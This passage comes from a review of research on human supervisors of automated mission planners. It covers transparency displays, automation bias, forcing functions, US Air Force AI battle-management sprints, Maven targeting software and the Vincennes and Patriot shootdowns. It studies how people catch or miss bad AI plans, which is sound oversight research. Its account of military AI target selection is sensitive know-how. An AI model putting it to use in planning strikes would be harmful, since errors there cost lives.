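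The evidence is weak, however. Roth and Schulte state that their results are not statistically significant, although they later call some of the differences significant. They measured performance by speed, so the study doesn't show whether the software led to better plans. Planning by hand may also have been slower partly because its buttons were further apart.

The pilots drew larger areas of uncertainty when the software made the proposal, so they seem to have known that their awareness was poor. This is mildly reassuring, because Endsley and Jones consider poor awareness more dangerous when it comes with high confidence.

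Pilots chose from several solutions almost as fast as they accepted a proposal, and choosing did not harm their awareness. But it increased their workload, because they often switched between solutions and had to take in a new map each time. In the search, the planner could offer two plans, one with aircraft 3 taking the strip and one with aircraft 2 keeping it. The supervisor would have to compare them but would not have to page through a dozen variations. Roth and Schulte developed a version with one optimised solution for each drone but did not include it in the experiment.

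Awareness also depends on how many systems a person watches at once. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, 12 undergraduates did the same total work with either one automated system at a time or two. Watching two raised their average workload score from 40 to 48 and lowered their self-rated awareness from 25 to 17. Awareness fell further when the two systems were of different kinds. A supervisor of four identical aircraft might therefore find it harder to keep track of them all if the coastguard replaced one with a boat.

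Transparency might restore some of the lost awareness. In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues applied the SAT levels to a planning associate, software that steps in to help a pilot plan a mission for several vehicles. Awareness and performance improved. The researchers could not confirm any change in trust, but this does not count against the SAT model. The experiment did not repeat the one with the helicopter pilots, so we do not know whether showing the reasons behind a single proposal would bring awareness back to the level of planning by hand.

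### Reviews of the evidence

Early reviewers were cautious about the benefits of transparency. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five experiments and found emerging evidence that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate. The evidence on awareness was less certain, and in one experiment participants' pupil size suggested a higher workload. More transparency did not consistently improve performance. In a similar review in 2020, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson also found the link between transparency and performance uncertain.

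van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more widely. They started with 1,714 articles and kept 17 experiments, about half of them military. Eight of the 17 used the SAT model. The overall trend was favourable: where people responded to proposals or supervised automated systems, transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload. Results varied with the task, the kind of software and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

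The review left out technical reports, a common way to maintain quality, but this can bias the results because researchers often publish disappointing findings only in such reports. The squad-robot experiment by Boyce and colleagues, which found no significant gain in awareness, appeared as an Army technical report. Experiments are also difficult to combine because teams interpret the SAT levels differently. One team may count a calculated score as reasoning and another as a forecast.

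More recent evidence comes from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected awareness and task performance but not workload. It concludes that supervisors need some insight into an automated system's reasoning.

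### Comparing the results

The table sorts the main findings by the effect of adding transparency.

| Outcome | Improved | No clear change | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or performance | Mercado and colleagues; Stowers and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues; Gegoff and colleagues, with a recommendation; first RoboLeader experiment, with the reason | Gegoff and colleagues, without a recommendation; second RoboLeader experiment, with the reason | Second RoboLeader experiment, with the age of the information |
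| Awareness | Xu and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues; later squad-robot experiment | Boyce and colleagues; second RoboLeader experiment | None |
| Workload | Xu and colleagues; Gegoff and colleagues | Mercado and colleagues; Stowers and colleagues; Boyce and colleagues; both RoboLeader experiments; later squad-robot experiment | Helldin's target classification experiment |
| Decision time | Gegoff and colleagues | Mercado and colleagues; first RoboLeader experiment | Stowers and colleagues; Helldin's target classification experiment |

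By count, the results favour transparency, especially for accuracy, and few experiments found the feared rise in workload. But several of the experiments share researchers, tasks or both, so their results are not independent. Four differences between the experiments help to explain why the results vary.

To catch a bad plan, a person needs to know what the planner assumed and what is actually true. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the display showed the planner's assumptions, and messages from outside the planner supplied the facts. Gegoff and colleagues put the true factors on the map, where students could compare them with the software's calculation. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the reason gave people information they could not get from the map, and it helped. In the second, the map already showed most of what they needed.

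In the search, a supervisor who knows that aircraft 1's battery gauge reads too low can catch that mistake from the level 2 line. If the planner has a wrong wind reading and nobody has another to compare it with, transparency will not reveal the error, and a neat list of reasons may make the bad plan more convincing. A designer can therefore list the planner's likely errors, note the fact that would expose each one, and check that the supervisor can see that fact.

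The effect of extra information on decision speed may depend on whether it saves work or adds reading. Decisions became faster when Gegoff and colleagues gave students scores they would otherwise have had to work out, but slower when Stowers and colleagues added more material to read and weigh. Under time pressure, "90%, or 70% with no change" is worth showing because the supervisor could not easily calculate it. A list of every past run behind those figures is better left for later.

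The software was wrong in 37.5% of missions in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and in 25% in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, so participants had good reason to check it. A planner that is wrong only 2% of the time would make two or three mistakes in 120 missions, and people might stop reading its reasons long before the first mistake. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about catching rare errors, which is what the supervisor of a good planner has to do.

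An unreliable planner causes the opposite problem, in which people begin to reject its good advice too. Gegoff and colleagues note evidence that transparency can reduce this. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tests this by crossing two levels of transparency with two levels of reliability. The researchers left out a level 1 display because it had consistently done badly in earlier work.

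How much the level 2 line helps may depend on what the supervisor already knows. Most participants were students who had learned the task that day, with rules the researchers had written for them. An experienced supervisor may know without help that a headwind will delay aircraft 2 on every leg, so the line may add little for her. But if she knows of a problem that the planner's model leaves out, such as a local wind that picks up every afternoon, the line lets her see that the planner has missed it.

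## Why supervisors accept wrong advice and what reduces it

Suppose the battery gauge on aircraft 1 reads too low. The recommendation at minute 23 to give the last strip to aircraft 3 is wrong, because aircraft 1 has enough charge to take it. The stated reason, that aircraft 1 would land below its 20% reserve, is still faithful to the planner's reasoning, because the planner used that reading.

A supervisor who approves the change without checking may be showing automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Most experiments on both have used short tasks outside mission planning, such as judging reviews or solving mazes. These tasks leave out much of a supervisor's work, but they let researchers test hundreds of people and change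 one feature of the advice at a time.

### How an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom analyse each explanation and instead form a general view of how good the system is, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. Fluent writing may add to the effect. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

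Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. If the supervisor can approve the move to aircraft 3 with one click but has to open three screens to reject it, the interface encourages over-reliance.

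Explanations also direct attention. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a book review that starts with praise and ends badly. If the software highlights only the praise to support its verdict of "positive", a reader may stop there and miss the ending. In the search, the line about the reserve draws the supervisor's attention to the low reading and away from the possibility that the gauge is faulty.

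None of these effects depends on the advice being right, so an explanation can raise acceptance of good and bad advice alike. If q is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the rise in acceptance of right ones and b is the rise in acceptance of wrong ones, then:

change in the share of correct responses = qa − (1 − q)b

Suppose the planner is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes the supervisor five percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. The share of correct responses rises by 3 points even though the supervisor approves more bad plans, because accepting more right advice adds 4 points and accepting more wrong advice subtracts only 1.

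### Do explanations add anything to a confidence figure?

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people recruited online, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. In many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anyone who followed it blindly did well. To avoid this, they chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions). They also paid a bonus for scores that participants could not reach on the reviews just by agreeing with the AI.

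Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer to the law question. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and the difference was not significant. Explanations also gave no significant gain on the other two tasks.

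On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to improve people's answers when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong, which the overall figures don't show. On the book reviews, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 5% higher with explanations than with confidence alone. Participants may have learned to be wary of the AI on those reviews because most people working alone could spot the mistakes it made.

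In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g measures the difference in standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on them.

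Whether the human or the AI was better at the task when working alone mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If the planner is better than the supervisor at dividing up search areas, her changes to the routes may make them worse on average. She is more likely to help by judging things she knows more about than the planner does, such as whether a gauge is reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing tasks this way, but only three of the experiments had tried it, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

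Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) defend explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit, and that in most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Such explanations save no work, so people either do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer.

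Five studies used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The studies had 731 participants in total, and some participants' results counted in more than one study.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | A highlighted route reduced it in the largest mazes (50 by 50) but not in smaller ones |
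| Form of the explanation | A route written as "left, up, right" led to more over-reliance than a highlighted one, and no less than having no explanation |
| Visibility of the error | When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers |
| Bonus for each correct maze | Over-reliance was lower at 50 cents than at 1 cent |

In the fifth study, people put a higher money value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to read.

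The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Vaccaro and colleagues averaged results from very different experiments, and real differences between those experiments account for nearly all the variation in the results. They had too few studies to test whether explanations help under particular conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe one condition under which explanations do help, and their result on the smallest mazes matches the earlier studies in which explanations failed to help.

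But explanations often help more with mazes than with missions. Every wrong route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line was certain to find the mistake. A false battery reading of 17% looks just as plausible as a true one. To make the fault equally visible, the display would need a second source, such as the charge expected after 23 minutes of flight, and would have to mark the difference. The supervisor can't quickly check an explanation such as "90% chance of success".

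### Results from 2025 and 2026

All these experiments used systems much less capable than today's. Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, an early language model that they trained to classify text, and Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated their AI. Newer systems write more fluently and may make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make over-reliance more or less common.

Newer studies found much the same pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), with 308 participants, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. Sources and visible contradictions give the reader something to check, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument.

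In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations written in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice or overruling wrong advice. It rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined several types of data into one piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type. However, the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong, so this is the kind of gain the formula above predicts when people simply accept more advice from a mostly reliable system. Giving separate advice for each type of data also made people less likely to correct wrong advice.

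*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason for caution about all of this evidence. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and gained by finishing quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. A mission supervisor is more like those experts, so the rates of over-reliance found among online workers may overstate hers.

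### What a survey shows about decisions under pressure

The largest experiment with a military task is an online survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults in nine countries images of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

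People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as automation bias among people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident in it. People also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and less often when they had done well during practice.

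Switching is an imperfect measure of over-reliance because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five (53%), barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Following a well-tested adviser was therefore often sensible. The survey is better evidence of what makes people defer to advice than of how often they defer too much.

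The survey's evidence about pressure is also limited. The seven-second limit left little time to think, but participants had no other aircraft to watch and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also got a suggestion in every round where they could change their answer, so the survey could not measure errors of omission. It randomly assigned a large sample, so it does show that a sentence about testing can change behaviour. The size of the effect could be quite different for a supervisor who is tired, interrupted and responsible for the result.

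*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to professional work because it tested pathologists, doctors who examine tissue samples. It found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. When pathologists followed wrong advice under time pressure, their answers seemed to move closer to it, so time pressure may make these errors worse.

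US Army cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public when identifying aircraft. This casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public could stand in for the fairly junior personnel who would do this work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' model puts the probability of following it at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

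Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test that. The cadets had also scored higher in practice (77%, against 52% for the public) and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while comparable members of the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

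The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is probably an overestimate. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, a participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence about whether cadets are as averse to algorithms as the public.

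### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. The first group includes cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. The others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

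| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The three forcing functions substantially reduced over-reliance and did not differ significantly from each other. But people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Participants also tended to rate lowest for trust and preference the designs with which they caught the most mistakes, the same mismatch as in the first RoboLeader experiment.

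Overall accuracy hardly changed because people with a forcing function also seem to have used good advice less. The averages in the table imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, although the researchers did not report a significant drop. On those figures, a forcing function raises accuracy by 19 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of recommendations are wrong. With a planner that is wrong 2% of the time, it would be worthwhile only if approving a bad plan were at least 13 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The difference in harm may be that large for a plan that could lose an aircraft, but probably not for one that moves a single strip.

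The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, a forcing function raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought, a statistically significant increase. Among others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient to remove.

In the search, before showing the planner's choice, the display could report the headwind and ask the supervisor which aircraft should take the strip. She would probably say aircraft 1. When the planner then recommended aircraft 3, the disagreement would lead her to check the battery reading. However, she might become attached to her first answer. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether right or wrong.

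### Showing evidence against the recommendation

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that covered the AI's two most likely answers. For a review, the software used one colour to highlight words that suggested a positive verdict and another for words that suggested a negative one. Another version, the adaptive explanation, gave both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, this made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their final answers.

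The researchers suggest two reasons. The adaptive version gave no warning when the AI made a mistake with high confidence, and someone who rightly doubts the AI still has to find the correct answer.

A more promising approach is to have people check the plan's assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing functions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The one focused on assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding, though participants thought a "what if" version was more helpful. Of these experiments, this one most resembles approving a mission plan, but the participants were not supervising aircraft in flight while they read.

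The display could prompt the supervisor to confirm the two assumptions most likely to change the recommendation, "headwind continues" and "aircraft 1's battery reading is correct". If she knew that the battery gauge had been unreliable before, the second prompt would remind her of that at the right moment. But if she had to confirm the same two lines every few minutes, she would soon confirm them without reading them.

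### Offering several plans

If the planner offers two plans, the supervisor has to compare them, because neither is presented as the answer. There is little evidence that this makes her less likely to accept wrong advice. The experiment with helicopter pilots suggested that choosing between solutions helps preserve awareness, but it did not measure whether the pilots rejected bad plans. Bansal and colleagues' test of two-sided explanations is indirect evidence, and those explanations did not improve accuracy overall.

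Several plans can also share one mistake. If the planner relies on a battery reading that is too low, it may offer one plan that uses aircraft 3 and another that uses aircraft 4, and even a careful comparison would not reveal that aircraft 1 was available. The plans would be more useful if at least one dropped a doubtful assumption. For example, the planner could show the best plan if the battery reading is right and the best plan if it is ten points too low. If the two plans differ, the supervisor knows the gauge is worth checking.

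### Stating uncertainty

A confidence figure takes little time to read, and in Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people who saw one did as well as those who also saw an explanation. But everyone who received AI help in the main experiment saw the AI's confidence, so the results do not show how much the figure contributed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference. Confidence information also did not improve accuracy in the Australian plan A and plan B task.

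A supervisor can use a low confidence figure to decide where to look, provided that the figures are well calibrated. RoBERTa's were not, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct them before showing them to anyone. Even a well-calibrated figure can be based on a false input, so wording such as "90% if the battery readings are correct" would help her see what to check.

### Practising on known system errors

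Supervisors could also practise with cases in which the planner is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every participant similar practice. In the small and medium mazes, the AI made two mistakes in ten practice questions, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Because everyone had this practice, the experiment cannot show whether it reduced over-reliance. Comparing the cadets with the public cannot show this either, because the two groups differed in many other ways.

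There is also some evidence that education is the weaker approach. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of medical diagnosis found that forcing functions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases. Practice on specific faults may work better than general warnings, but that would need to be tested separately.

The need for practice may grow as planners improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Simulator exercises with planted errors would let a supervisor see bad plans that a good planner rarely produces. The exercises should include faults that look normal on the screen, such as a low battery reading on a fully charged aircraft. They should also include good plans that look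 strange, because practice with bad plans alone could teach her to reject good ones.

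## Military exercises, accidents and recent incidents

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI tools that propose plans to battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Each test is a two-week experiment called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams develop prototypes, and American and allied personnel try them in a simulated battle in Las Vegas. These exercises are closer to real command than most laboratory tasks, but their published results mostly concern how fast the software produces usable plans.

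### How the DASH experiments measured speed and validity

The first sprint, in April 2025, covered the choice of possible actions, such as attacking a target or resupplying a unit. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes how battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. With the prototypes, their average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions.

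Everyone used the prototypes second, so practice may explain part of the gain, as in the Army's test of its Comparator Display. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team, said the software's errors were "on par with human error". If he meant that a similar share of solutions were wrong, a tool that produces three times as many valid solutions also produces about three times as many wrong ones.

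The second sprint, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a target. It compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by people alone and by people using the software. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

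If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and even at 90%, 600 would be. Checking them all within the hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. The software therefore has to rank its solutions and hide most of them, so the supervisor has to rely on the ranking as well as on the plans she sees.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the Air Force team, said the software could produce a bad plan, such as one that matches an infrared weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. He said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans. A plan that ignores cloud can look reasonable to a supervisor who isn't thinking about the weather, so a line such as "assumes clear sky" would help her catch the mistake.

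In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action, or proposed military plans. A bomber's course of action might include its route, refuelling and the suppression of air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid.

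The difference is striking, but it is between the best of several tools and people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who then led the Air Force team, gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Participants received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered details. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations.

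Henley does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", or say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which came from software. The simulation in the third sprint could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for instance by closing an airfield. The 97% is therefore not evidence that the tools could now allow for weather, including cloud.

Producing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH joined the three steps the service had already tested, feeding each company's output into the next company's tool. If each step were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right 91% of the time, and all 13 would be right 67% of the time. Later steps might correct earlier mistakes or build on them. A supervisor who sees only the final plan would struggle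 to tell which step introduced an error.

### Whether anyone measured the noticing of errors

The published DASH results don't show how well people caught bad plans, because the 97% figure describes the software's proposals before anyone accepted or rejected them. To show what people contributed, the Air Force would have to report acceptances and rejections separately, as Mercado and colleagues did.

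Some of the necessary data may exist. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded performance, workload and teamwork in the second sprint, but the official summary gives no figures for errors caught. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the participants in MASH as expert evaluators who stress-tested the software's logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. Because their job was to find faults, they probably caught more bad plans than people trying to finish a mission would.

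The only speed figure from MASH is one captain's estimate that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it previously needed for one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

A sprint in July 2026 came closer to testing departures during a mission. The rules of engagement changed during its scenario, so an action allowed when a crew planned it could later break them. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software measured how crews carried out the process with and without the companies' tools. Henley gives no figure for how quickly anyone noticed that a plan no longer complied. That delay would have been a good measure, because the organisers knew exactly when the rules changed.

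Participants' trust rose during the third sprint. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them as a starting point is sensible if the user recognises the missing 20%. But the first RoboLeader experiment showed that a rise in trust is no substitute for counting errors.

The Air Force expects that people will do less of the planning. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a "human-on-the-loop" as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has made, prioritised and sequenced all the recommendations. This supervisor still approves the plan, unlike the National Academies' on-the-loop operator. But she may lose awareness, as the helicopter pilots seemed to when the software gave them a single proposal.

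### Planning in Maven Smart System and Thunderforge

Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, is already used in war. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and other data on one map. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a public demonstration in March 2026 of how a user turns a detection into a target, considers proposed courses of action and sends the chosen one to be carried out, all in one system. He said this had previously taken eight or nine systems.

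*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Maven's algorithm ranks the aircraft and other assets that could carry out a strike. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to reach the target, then order the strike and follow its effects through surveillance feeds. The analysis does not mention a function that compares the strike with its plan and alerts the user when they differ. Without one, the person watching the feed has to notice any departure.

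Public measures of Maven's performance concern speed and staffing. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every three minutes. Because many people worked at once, this rate isn't the time each decision took. The total also doesn't show how many proposed targets were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones were rejected.

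CSIS also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison suggests a very large saving in labour, but it doesn't isolate Maven's effect, because an exercise differs from a war and much other technology had changed in two decades.

More people are about to depend on Maven. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a formal programme with its own budget by the end of September, and wrote that this would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. Army instructors are preparing an eight-hour practical course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (2026). In eight hours, operators will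 have little time to learn the controls and also practise with bad recommendations.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a system that helps headquarters plan whole campaigns. The unit told Defense One (2025) that it expected the system to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". Scale AI leads the work for the US commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. AI agents simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to the contract announcement that MeriTalk reported. Planners could use such simulations to look for weaknesses in a plan, as long as the simulations aren't built on the same mistaken assumptions.

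Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, a director at the command, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* that this was the first time it had used online AI tools for the purpose. Scale AI claims in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, that AI agents can cut planning time by 36%, but does not say how it got the figure. The official statements about Maven and Thunderforge do not report how often users noticed a bad plan, or a departure from a plan under way.

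### USS Vincennes, 1988

Accident inquiries describe human error in more detail than these exercises do. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had access to the system's recordings.

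The recordings showed the airliner climbing continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain believed he faced an attack by an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Fogarty's team found Aegis had worked as designed. The mistake began when an operator reported a military identification signal, which probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had just left. Others then became convinced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14. The investigators thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack led the crew to distort later information without realising it, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding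 to fire.

The display made the mistake harder to correct. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a smaller readout. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, remember it and compare it with the next one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

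The crew believed one another while the system held the correct altitude, so the accident is a poor example of automation bias, in which people wrongly accept a machine's advice. The same error could occur with a modern planner if a supervisor expected trouble with aircraft 2 and misread a normal report as confirmation. A trend visible at a glance, shown for example by an upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol, requires less memory and is harder to misreport.

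### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks and classifies objects and can fire at them with little human involvement. In two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war, the automated system itself was wrong. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq.

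The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado published its findings in 2004. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its symbol on the display appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal but received none, and the board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

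The board found that Patriot's criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world and were not specific to the threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training also focused on generic threats and did not prepare them to identify false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

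The battery also could not easily check the classification against another source. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited its access to information about the wider air war.

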